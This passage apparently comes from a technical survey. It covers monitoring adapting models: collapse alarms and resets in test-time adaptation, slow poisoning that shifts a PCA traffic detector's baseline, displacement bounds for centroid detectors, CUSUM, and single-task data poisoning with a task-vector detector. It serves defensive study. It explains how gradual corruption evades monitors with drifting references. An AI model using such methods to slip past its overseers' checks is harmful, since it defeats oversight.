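Niu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the most severe distortions, with the pictures arriving in class order. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-Base). The figures are accuracies averaged over the 15 distortions.

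| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy loss only | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and the shifted gradient | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With the filter, the shifted gradient and resets | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The benefit of the resets came entirely from two distortions on the vision transformer. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost. When the researchers mixed all 15 distortions in one stream, the resets made no difference to either network.

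The alarm missed a failure in the same experiments. On pictures with elastic distortion, ResNet-50 was right 18.7% of the time without adaptation but only 9.2% with SAR, whether or not resets were enabled. Its predictions had presumably not become certain enough to bring m below 0.2. An operator without labels would not have noticed the drop in accuracy either.

Resets also do little if the adaptation method is unstable. Adding them to Tent raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the unadapted network's 30.6%. On fog, Tent with resets reached 8.9%, compared with 33.6% without adaptation. After each reset, the model starts from the same weights and adapts to the same kind of images, so it is likely to collapse again.

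A low loss can also cause a false alarm. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 98% and one other class 2%, the entropy is about 0.1. A long run of such easy pictures would trigger a reset even though nothing was wrong.

### Resets on a fixed schedule

An operator can avoid having to detect corruption by resetting the model regularly. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) restored the starting weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures, regardless of how well the model was performing. They compared this with other methods on streams of 7.5 million pictures. The distortion changed gradually from one type to another, but the difficulty for an unadapted model stayed constant. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model, a broader definition that includes damaged models whose predictions aren't dominated by one class.

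| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA selects and weights pictures by the entropy of the model's predictions and by how much those predictions differ from earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, and RDumb uses ETA's loss but regularly resets the model. On an older stream a tenth as long, ETA showed no sign of collapse and reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, so a developer who tested only on that stream would have judged ETA safe.

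Resetting the weights on a schedule limits how long any damage to them can last, including damage that no alarm would detect, but it also erases useful adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises the large drop in accuracy after each reset and questions whether one interval suits every stream.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested this by randomly varying how long each distortion lasted. They added RDumb's reset schedule to ROID, a more stable adaptation method. The resets raised accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% on a hard stream with regular changes, but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when the changes were irregular. On the irregular stream, the schedule still raised the accuracy of ETA, which collapses easily, from 1.8% to 11.9%.

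### Distance from the starting model

A system can also slow its own learning as it moves away from the starting model. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, do this with a method called PeTTA. It tracks the average features of each predicted class, where features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification. PeTTA compares them with the averages for the original training data:

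γ = 1 − e^(−d²)

Here d² is the squared distance between the two averages, scaled by the normal variation of each feature. PeTTA averages γ over the classes it predicts in the batch, then multiplies the update rate by 1 − γ and the strength of the pull towards the starting weights by γ. γ is 0.63 at d² = 1 and 0.95 at d² = 3, where the update rate is a twentieth of its normal value. PeTTA also penalises differences between the current and starting models' predictions.

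Hoang and colleagues tested PeTTA by repeating the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C 20 times. The accuracy of an earlier method, RoTTA, rose from 31.7% on the first pass to 38.2% on the third, but had fallen to 0.4% by the twentieth. PeTTA's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 39.8% over the 20 passes. On a smaller dataset with ten classes, RoTTA eventually labelled almost every animal "deer" and almost every vehicle "airplane". A collapsed model can therefore still predict more than one class, and collapse tends to merge classes that the starting model already represented similarly.

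Penalising distance from the starting weights hardly helped. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 6.6% without the penalty, at most 7.5% with a penalty of fixed strength, and 7.3% when γ controlled the strength. Accuracy reached 38.0% when PeTTA also kept its predictions close to those of the starting model, and 39.5% when γ controlled the update rate as well. In this experiment, changes in the model's weights were a much poorer guide than changes in its predictions.

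PeTTA also beat RDumb, which averaged 27.2%. However, Hoang and colleagues say their version of RDumb resets after every 1,000 pictures, whereas the original resets after every 64,000. Resetting that often would have left it little time to adapt.

Lim and colleagues got the opposite result when they reran both methods in shared software. On the long streams of Press and colleagues, PeTTA reached 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% accuracy at the three levels of difficulty, while ETA with RDumb's schedule reached 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8%. PeTTA stayed above the unadapted model on average in all of their tests, so it prevented collapse by that measure, but it adapted much less than ETA with RDumb's schedule.

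PeTTA needs a sample of data like the original training data to compute its reference averages. It also assumes that a well-adapted network converts distorted pictures into nearly the same features as clean ones. If the objects themselves changed, for example because a new style of car became common, γ could rise and slow learning that the model needed.

### Collapse detection since 2025

Recent detectors measure how predictions are distributed over the classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* proposes averaging the class scores over a batch, converting the averages into probabilities and computing their entropy. When the model is confident, each picture's entropy is near 0. The entropy of the average prediction is also near 0 if the model assigns every picture to one class, but it stays high if the model assigns them to many different classes. The second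 entropy therefore distinguishes collapse from ordinary confidence, which SAR's alarm cannot do.

A batch that really contains only one class can look like collapse. Lim and colleagues therefore compare the concentration of the predictions with a moving average of its past values, because the average adapts to streams with uneven classes. The system resets as soon as the current concentration exceeds the average, with no safety margin, so ordinary fluctuations can also trigger resets. In one experiment, lowering the threshold caused more false alarms but improved accuracy. The researchers argue that learning from a heavily skewed batch would have biased the model anyway.

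False alarms also do less harm here because the system resets only some of the layers, starting with those nearest the output. With ROID as the adaptation method, it reached 22.2% accuracy on the hard streams, compared with 15.4% for RDumb's schedule. In a separate test on one hard stream, resetting at a fixed interval instead of using the detector lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 17.2%, and resetting all layers lowered it to 16.0%.

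This detector needs a batch, but a camera may deliver one picture at a time, with long runs of the same object. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, solve this by storing one picture for each class. The memory starts with artificial pictures that the original model classifies with high confidence, and recent real ones gradually replace them. The current model periodically reclassifies the whole memory. A healthy model with 1,000 classes should assign about 0.1% of the stored pictures to each class. If one class receives more than 25%, the system restores the starting weights and the artificial pictures.

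The order of the incoming pictures does not directly affect this test, but the test's reference is only partly fixed because the adapting model itself assigns each new picture to a class. The test would also miss a collapse spread evenly over five classes, because each would receive 20% of the pictures, which is below the 25% threshold.

Hwang and colleagues ran their system and six others through the 15 distortions in sequence, one picture at a time. The official version of SAR reached 44% accuracy on the third distortion but less than 2% on each of the last four. On pictures with altered brightness it reached 6%, while the starting weights without adaptation give about 69%. SAR's resets had either not occurred or not helped for long. Over all 15 distortions, their system averaged 40.8% and SAR 12.7%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, also regularises the network's internal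 features to try to prevent collapse earlier.

Whether a method collapses can depend on chance. In 100 runs on foggy images, with only the random seed changed between runs, three recent methods fell below 5% accuracy 33%, 62% and 66% of the time. SAR and the new system never did. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that a method is safe to leave running.

### Malicious pictures

Anyone who can submit pictures to an adapting classifier can influence what it learns. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites earlier attacks in which a few malicious test pictures substantially lowered accuracy. With batch normalization, such pictures can immediately affect how the network classifies other pictures in the same batch, because they change the mean and variance it uses for the whole batch.

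Attacks that lower accuracy overall or for an entire class are relatively easy to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice, in which the adapted model misclassifies only pictures that carry a trigger and its other predictions look normal. This resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not alter the original training data or weights.

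An alarm for low entropy or concentrated predictions would probably miss this attack, since most pictures still receive ordinary predictions spread over many classes. A scheduled reset would remove the change from the weights even if nobody had noticed the attack, but the attacker could submit the pictures again. Resets don't protect against interference through batch normalization, which alters the predictions for the current batch before any weight has changed.

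## Gradual poisoning of a network anomaly detector

SAR's entropy threshold and PeTTA's starting model stay the same however long the classifier runs. Many other monitors learn what is normal from recent data and retrain regularly to follow legitimate change. If corruption grows slowly enough, their normal range shifts with it and they raise no alarm.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this failure in a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries internet traffic between cities. An attacker adds smaller amounts of traffic along a route for some time before the flood, and the detector learns to treat large volumes there as normal.

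### The residual test

The network, Abilene, connected 12 locations in the United States. A flow is the traffic that enters at one location and leaves at another, and Abilene had 144 of them. Every five minutes the operator measured the total volume on each of 54 links, but not the volume of each flow. Many flows share a link, so a surge in one flow can go unnoticed in the total.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation in the 54 link volumes. After subtracting the average, the detector splits each measurement y into two parts:

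y = y_n + y_a

The normal part y_n lies along the main directions, and the residual y_a is the remainder. The detector raises an alarm if ‖y_a‖² exceeds a threshold Q, which it estimates from the residuals in its training data.

Suppose a network has two links whose volumes normally rise and fall together, so the main direction is (1, 1). A flood raises the first link by 6 and leaves the second unchanged. The normal part of (6, 0) is (3, 3) and the residual is (3, −3), with a squared length of 18. If Q is 8, the alarm goes off. Now suppose extra variation on the first link has turned the main direction to (2, 1). The same flood leaves a residual of (1.2, −2.4), with a squared length of 7.2, so the detector misses it.

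### Slow growth over several weeks

The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding the measurements that had raised an alarm. To test it, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated a flood in each of the 144 flows at each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals in a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of these floods.

In the first test, the attacker added all the extra traffic within one week and could see the traffic on only one link. When the extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods. At 20%, its residuals separated floods from normal traffic barely better than chance, so adjusting the threshold Q could not have fixed this.

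They then raised the average volume by a fixed percentage each week. After three weeks, the detector missed more than 70% of floods with 15% weekly growth and 50% with 5% weekly growth. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, close to the roughly 18% increase needed to reach the same 50% miss rate in a single week. But in the slow attack, each week differed little from the one before.

The detector's rejection rate gave little warning of the poisoning. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic each week. At 15% it rejected more at first, but within about a month the traffic it had accepted distorted its model so much that the rejection rate fell to the level of the slower attacks. An operator watching that rate would have seen what looked like an improvement while the detector was failing.

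These multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no trend from week to week. The real six-month Abilene record changed too much for PCA to work consistently from one week to the next. The simulation was an easy case because the detector did not have to distinguish poisoning from ordinary drift.

Keeping more than four main directions does not solve the problem either, as Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

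### The robust replacement

PCA is easy to distort because it looks for the directions with the largest variance. Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can dominate it. The replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, looks for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, the measure of spread in the K2 Team's z-score. It replaces the average measurement with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. It sets the threshold by fitting a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution, again using medians.

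*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares the two detectors by how many floods they catch at each false-alarm rate. They performed almost equally well on clean data. When a single week of poisoning added 10% to the traffic, the original detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. ANTIDOTE also discarded more of the contaminated training data.

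The original detector had weak points even without poisoning. Over 24 weeks, it consistently left small residuals for traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles, so floods on those routes would have been easy to miss. ANTIDOTE left larger residuals for nearly all flows, although both detectors were moderately vulnerable on one flow at Washington.

Medians give this protection only while most of the data are uncorrupted. The median absolute deviation tolerates contamination in almost half the measurements, but a slow change that reaches most of them also moves the median. ANTIDOTE also retrains on recent traffic, so its reference can still move. The K2 Team's z-score uses the same robust statistics but does not detect steady rises.

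### From residuals to losses and gradients

A residual, like a training loss, measures how badly a model fitted to earlier data predicts new data. For a linear model whose loss is the squared residual, (θ·x − y)², the gradient is 2(θ·x − y)·x, which is proportional to the residual. If the model learns to predict corrupted data, the residual, the loss and the gradient all shrink.

The thresholds have the same weakness. The network detector estimates Q from last week's residuals, and loss monitors similarly rely on recent batches, so corrupted data that don't trigger the alarm affect the next threshold.

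Even if the operator fixes the loss threshold, the model still adapts. Once it has trained on suspicious data, similar data produce a lower loss. To remove this effect, the operator also has to fix either the model or the inputs. Running a frozen copy of the model on incoming data shows how the data have changed. To see how the model has changed, the operator can run the current model on a fixed set of inputs.

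### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly a moving reference can go wrong. Their detector is simpler than PCA. It keeps the average c of its n training points and raises an alarm if a new point x is farther than r from it:

‖x − c‖ > r

Each point that the detector accepts becomes part of the average. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector exactly and can add points but not change existing ones. They measure the damage by the displacement D, which is the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction divided by r. When D is 1, the detector accepts points in that direction up to twice as far from the original centre as before.

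An accepted point lies at most r from the current centre, so it can move an average over n points by at most r/n. If the detector remembers everything, n grows with every point and each new one counts for less. After i bad points, the total is at most 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i), which gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To follow legitimate change, however, the detector has to forget. If it always averages over n points and drops one for each it adds, the influence of a new point never declines. The worst case is then

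D = i/n

The number of bad points the attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the displacement if the detector keeps all past points, but only in proportion to it if the detector discards old ones. The table shows this number for n starting at 1,000.

| Displacement D | Detector remembers everything | Detector forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | At least 19,086 | 3,000 |
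| 5 | At least 147,413 | 5,000 |

Which point the detector drops makes little difference. The formula D = i/n holds exactly if the detector drops the equivalent of an average point, and on average if it drops a random one. Dropping the oldest point is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also simulated dropping the point nearest to the new one. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of bad points, and with many coordinates it moved faster than under the other rules. A larger window slows the attack but also slows the detector's adaptation to real change.

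These bounds assume that the attacker supplies every new point. In practice, honest points also arrive and pull the centre back. Suppose that a share ν of the stream is bad and that honest points still average to the original centre. Each bad point moves the centre forward by at most 1/n of a radius, while each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)·D, so the expected displacement cannot exceed

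D = ν/(1 − ν)

With 10% bad points, the attack can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii, however long it lasts. With 50%, the limit is a full radius. The window size affects how soon the centre approaches the limit but not the limit itself.

This reassuring result depends on the detector accepting all honest points, which Kloft and Laskov call an artificial assumption. Once the centre has moved, the detector may reject honest points on the far side, so they no longer pull the centre back. They therefore also analyse a detector that stops learning when it rejects too many honest points, and find that this restricts the attacker too. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits supported the theory.

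### Adding up small deviations

A monitor that judges each value separately can miss a small shift that continues for a long time. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Suppose that healthy values x have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and that corruption would raise the mean by δ. The logarithm of how much more probable x is after the change than before it is

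δ·(x − μ − δ/2)

Positive values are evidence for a change and negative values are evidence against it. Adding them up from the start of the change gives the total evidence, but the operator does not know when the change started. The test therefore uses the largest total over all possible starting points. There is a simple way to update this maximum: whenever the running total falls below zero, start again from zero. Dividing by δ and writing k for δ/2 gives

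S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is half the shift that the operator most wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary noise from accumulating.

The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations. The last column comes from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed noise.

| Shift in the mean | Average push on S per step | Steps to alarm without noise | Average steps with noise |
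|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.5 | About 10 | About 10 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | About 50 | About 26 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | Never | About 60 |
| None | −0.5 | Never | About 930 |

Noise shortens the wait for the 0.6 shift because restarting S at zero discards chance falls but keeps chance rises. A shift below 0.5 pushes S downwards on average, so only chance fluctuations can set off the alarm, though they do so much sooner than when nothing has changed. Lowering k would detect small shifts more reliably, but h would have to rise to keep false alarms as rare.

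The test also helps with rollback, since the last step at which S was zero estimates when the change began. This estimate is usually close for a sudden shift, but for a slow rise it is later than the true start.

### What happens when μ follows the data

So far μ has been fixed. Suppose the loss rises by 0.001 standard deviations per step, without noise. The rise passes k = 0.5 after 500 steps, and S reaches 5 about 100 steps later. S was last zero near step 500, so a checkpoint from just before then would already contain more than 80% of the rise at the time S reaches 5.

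If μ is instead the average of the last 200 values, it lags about 100 steps behind. The difference x − μ settles at 0.1, well below k, so the test detects the rise only by chance. The test can also miss a sudden shift if the window is too short, because μ moves close to the new level before S can reach 5. Without noise, the window must cover at least 40 steps to detect a shift of 1, and at least 600 steps to detect a shift of 0.6.

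The same problem arises when operators compare checkpoints. Suppose a model's test score falls by 0.1 points with every update, and the release system blocks any checkpoint whose score has dropped by at least 1 point. If the system compares each checkpoint with the previous one, it measures a drop of 0.1 points every time and never blocks a release, even after 100 updates have lowered the score by 10 points. It would block the release after ten updates if it compared each checkpoint with a fixed starting checkpoint.

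Comparing the model with its checkpoint from ten updates ago would also catch this decline, but it would miss a decline half as fast. Any reference that stays a constant number of updates behind the model will miss a decline that is slow enough. A fixed reference can in principle catch a decline at any rate, although noise in the scores can hide a slow one for a long time.

### Detection thresholds with a fixed baseline

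In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Zhe Hong (2026) tested how fast a gradual corruption must grow for a monitor with a fixed baseline to detect it. The experiments used four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. A separate neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and the monitors tracked the network's squared prediction error. Each trial began with 300 clean steps, which set the baseline. Over the next 700 steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings.

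The monitors used the average, variance or percentiles of the error. In all cases, the share of trials with an alarm rose sharply from near 0% to near 100% as the corruption rate increased. The corruption rate at which this rise occurred depended on the robot and the monitor's settings. For the monitor based on average error, the rise occurred between 0.0001 and 0.001 per step on Ant and between 0.007 and 0.012 on Hopper.

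A more accurate prediction network did not improve detection. Larger networks had smaller errors, but the spread of their errors also shrank, so the z-scores stayed about the same. Low error on clean data did not mean good detection either. Hopper had the lowest baseline error of the four robots, but corruption had to be faster on Hopper than on the others to set off an alarm.

Hong concludes that the system absorbs corruption below the threshold as normal variation. A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the trials were short. An error that grows by 0.0001 per step reaches only 0.07 in 700 steps, but it would reach 0.7 in 7,000. With a fixed baseline, the system might detect slower corruption in a longer trial, so these thresholds are not necessarily permanent limits.

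Hong also reports that no monitor detected an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, and calls this a fundamental limit of monitoring prediction error. That claim is too strong, because at the same nominal intensity of 0.01, the steady error grew to 7 by the end of the trial, while the wave never exceeded 0.01. The explanation that positive and negative errors cancel is also doubtful, because the monitors used squared errors, which do not cancel. The monitors did miss the largest wave, with a height of 0.5, even though some of them caught steady errors that stayed below 0.5. But the zero detection rates are hard to reconcile with the Walker2d results, where the monitors raised false alarms in 12–44% of trials with almost no corruption.

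The results for Hopper show why detection delay matters. At a corruption rate of 0.05 per step, the robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any monitor had raised an alarm, because the monitors needed about 50 steps of corrupted data. Hopper was unstable and fell in about half of the trials even with almost no corruption, but corruption made it fall sooner.

The cumulative-sum test raised false alarms in more than 95% of trials without corruption in these experiments. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that vary over time even when nothing is wrong, whereas the test assumes stable noise. Long trials also make false alarms more likely. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, even ideal noise would cause a false alarm in about half of all 700-step periods. An operator should therefore set k and h using healthy runs of the system itself that last at least as long as the period between planned reviews.

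### Legitimate change and the fixed reference

One objection to a fixed reference is that it also flags legitimate concept drift, and the Abilene data support this. If PCA could not work consistently from one week to the next on real traffic, a model of the first week would have been of little use six months later. Kloft and Laskov similarly argue that a detector that never forgets old data defeats the purpose of learning online.

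But a detector can adapt to recent traffic while a separate check measures how far it has moved from a trusted starting point. An alarm from this check can mean that the total change is large enough for someone to find out what caused it. It doesn't have to mean corruption or stop the system automatically. In the example with a loss of 0.1 points per update, a review would come every ten updates. If a new checkpoint appeared every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer, that would be about one review every two days.

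As with the slab filter, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the stream. If the change is legitimate, the operator can approve a new reference. But if reviewers approve every alarm as routine, the reference moves again, but in larger steps. This drift is easier to notice if the operator also keeps the original reference and records the total distance from it.

The choice of measurement also affects how many reviews drift will cause. Average traffic can grow for good reasons, and a language model's loss can rise because users have started asking about new subjects. Neither change should alter the answers to settled factual questions, so testing the model on a fixed set of them causes fewer false alarms from drift than tracking its loss on incoming text. The fixed set also covers less, since corruption may affect something nobody thought to include.

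Stopping the learner automatically, as Kloft and Laskov's rule does, is riskier because real drift would also trigger the stop, just when the model needs to adapt.

A separate drift detector could help decide which changes deserve attention, but Korycki and Krawczyk argue that attackers can mislead it too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines this risk for tools that look for changes in malware.

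## Checking how the weights change between tasks

Continual learning often divides the incoming data into tasks, such as new groups of classes for an image classifier. The boundary between two tasks is a convenient point to check the weights. The operator can save them, train on the new task, and examine how they changed before continuing. If the change looks wrong, the operator can restore the saved weights and skip the task.

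*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of check against an attacker with very little access.

### Poisoning a single task

In single-task poisoning, the attacker supplies the data for one task and cannot see the model or any other task's data. Most earlier attacks on continual learning assumed access to several tasks or to the model, which Pawlak and colleagues consider unrealistic. But an operator who buys data from many providers may well train on one provider's data as a separate task. That provider then controls the entire task, even if their data would make up a small part of a combined dataset, so defences that search for a few bad examples among many good ones are of little use.

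In the uniform version of the attack, the attacker blurs every picture in the task and leaves the labels correct. In the "bait" version, the attacker blurs only the pictures from half of the classes, so that the classifier can separate the classes by their blur instead of by what the pictures show.

Pawlak and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. They divided CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, into one task of 50 classes and five tasks of 10 classes each. They trained each classifier without stored pictures from earlier tasks, using one of two methods to limit forgetting. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old model's on the new pictures. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

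The table shows accuracy on clean test images at the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, with the third task poisoned. Joint training means training on all the classes at once.

| Training | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Joint, uniform blur | 94.1% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| Joint, bait | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
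| LwF, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| LwF, uniform blur | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| LwF, bait | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

With joint training, only the poisoned classes lost accuracy. With LwF, blurring a single class lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. On CIFAR-100, the uniform attack mainly made the model forget earlier tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 30.6% to about 17%, while accuracy on later tasks fell by only 1.1 points. The bait attack lowered accuracy on both by about 7 points. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned to rely on a false cue such as blur learns later classes less well.

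When the researchers made LwF's constraint on preserving its old outputs ten times stronger, the bait attack's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1 points.

The word "devastating" in the paper's title fits LwF better than EWC. On CIFAR-100, the attacks lowered EWC's average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, from 33.9%, and hardly affected later tasks. The attacker also needs to control nearly all the pictures in the chosen classes, because blurring 80% of them did much less harm than blurring them all. Classifiers that stored 2,000 old pictures and trained on them alongside the new ones lost almost no accuracy on the other tasks. The stored pictures were always clean in these tests, but an operator could not count on that in practice.

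Validation accuracy gives little warning of corruption. The operator usually sets aside part of the new data for validation, so the validation pictures have the same blur as the training pictures, and the model does reasonably well on them. Also, nobody knows in advance how accurate the model should be on an unfamiliar task. The training loss presumably has the same weakness, so the remaining option is to check how the model's weights change.

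### Why the weight norm is a weak check

If training changes the weights θ by Δ, the new norm follows from

‖θ + Δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2θ·Δ + ‖Δ‖²

When the change is at a right angle to the weights, the middle term is zero, so a change of length 10 raises a norm of 100 only to √10,100, or about 100.5. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this case is not rare. If the weights turn through 60 degrees, they can move by 100 while the norm stays at exactly 100.

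The task vector (the weights after a task minus the weights before it) avoids this problem because it keeps both the length and direction of the change.

How far the weights move during a task depends on the directions of its many small steps as well as their lengths. If n steps each have length s, the square of the total distance is n·s² plus the dot products of all pairs of different steps. These products average out to about zero when the directions are random, so the distance is about s·√n, but it is s·n when every step points the same way. For example, 10,000 steps of length 0.001 move the weights about 0.1 if their directions are random and 10 if they all point the same way.

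Even partly aligned steps can move the weights much further than random ones. If each of 10,000 steps has length 0.001, with a tenth of that length in a common direction, the common parts add up to a distance of 1, while the random parts add up to about 0.1. Two individual steps would have an average cosine similarity of only 0.01, so the pattern would be much easier to see in the total change than by comparing neighbouring steps.

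But training on a clean task also moves the weights consistently in one direction, since that is how a model learns. A long task vector therefore shows that the model has learned something, and the operator needs to know how clean tasks normally change the weights before calling the vector suspicious.

### Growth on clean data

Weights can grow steadily even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of up to 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels rearranged differently. The average size of the weights kept rising. The networks at first became better at learning new versions, then gradually became worse.

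Weights also kept growing in the network controlling a simulated walking robot whose task never changed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The growth in these experiments was a sign of trouble, but the data was clean, so an operator who took the growth as evidence of poisoning would have been wrong.

Penalizing large weights stopped the growth on the digits and reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes unbounded weight growth as one of the main causes of plasticity loss and presents a method that scales the weights down at every training step. Monitoring the weight norm would be even less useful in such a system, because the rescaling keeps the norm within bounds whatever the model learns.

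Other results make the connection between weight size and plasticity look weaker. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* studied language models trained on eight languages in repeated cycles. The weights of a 53-million-parameter model grew steadily over the first seven cycles while the model got better at learning Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. A 106-million-parameter model began to get worse at learning Vietnamese around the eighth cycle, and its weights shrank from then until the twentieth.

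*Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that weight size on a continual version of ImageNet depended on the network's architecture rather than on the training method. It also describes how dormant neurons can lower the weight norm. They receive no gradient, so nothing counteracts weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. A falling norm may therefore mean that part of the network has stopped contributing. A fixed limit on the norm would miss this, and an alarm for any fall would also go off during normal weight decay.

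### A detector calibrated on one clean task

Pawlak and colleagues describe their detector as based on task vectors, but their algorithm compares activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on, rather than the weights themselves. It works as follows:

1. Save the model, then train it on the new task.
2. Run the task's pictures through the saved model and the new one. For each layer, average the activations over the pictures and compute the distance between the two averages.
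3. Add up these distances from the first layer to the last, and plot the running total against the layer number.
4. Draw a straight line from the first point to the last, and measure its angle β with the horizontal.
5. If β exceeds a threshold α, restore the saved model and skip the task.

Suppose a network has four layers and a clean task changes their average activations by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total of these changes rises from 0.2 at the first layer to 1.4 at the fourth, which gives a slope of 0.4 per layer and an angle of 22 degrees. If a poisoned task changes the activations of the last three layers twice as much, the slope is 0.8 and the angle is 39 degrees.

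The slope is the average distance over all layers except the first. So although the detector uses an angle, it measures how far the activations have moved and ignores the direction. It can also miss changes that raise an activation for some pictures and lower it for others, because these partly cancel in the average.

To set α, the operator chooses an early task known to be clean and trains on it several times with different random seeds. Each run gives an angle, and α can be the largest angle, a high percentile, or the largest angle minus the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). The table shows the results on CIFAR-100.

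| Threshold α | Uniform attacks detected | Bait attacks detected | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Largest minus interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The bait attack did more damage to later tasks but was harder to detect, because half of the pictures in the task were clean.

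These rates come from a small sample. Pawlak and colleagues describe a test set with 92% clean tasks, but their percentages fit 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, or 69% clean. If so, the 2% false alarm rate is one clean task wrongly flagged out of 45, and the true rate could plausibly be from below 0.1% to about 12%.

Alarms are also less useful when attacks are rare. With the 90th-percentile threshold and 80 bait attacks among 1,000 tasks, the operator could expect 56 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. With only 10 attacks, the operator could expect 7 correct alarms and 22 false ones. If the system acts on alarms automatically, each false alarm means the model loses a whole task and never learns those classes.

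### What the operator must know about clean tasks

The detector relies on the assumption that a clean task later in the sequence will change the network about as much as the early one did. The researchers made this more likely to hold by calibrating on the second task, which had ten classes, like the tasks they tested. A task with more classes, or with pictures from a new kind of camera, might change the activations more even if its data were clean. All the clean test tasks came from CIFAR-100, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often real concept drift would cause a false alarm.

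The reference task must also be clean. If an attacker poisoned it, the threshold would probably be too high for all later tasks. Poisoning the first task did by far the most damage in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Pawlak and colleagues point out that an operator has more control over the first task than over later ones and can inspect it more carefully.

Because the threshold α is fixed, poisoned tasks cannot gradually raise it. But the detector compares each new model only with the model just before the task, so a series of changes, each below α, can add up to a large change without triggering an alarm. Test scores can decline unnoticed in the same way when a release system compares each checkpoint only with the previous one.

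### When no learner of this type can succeed

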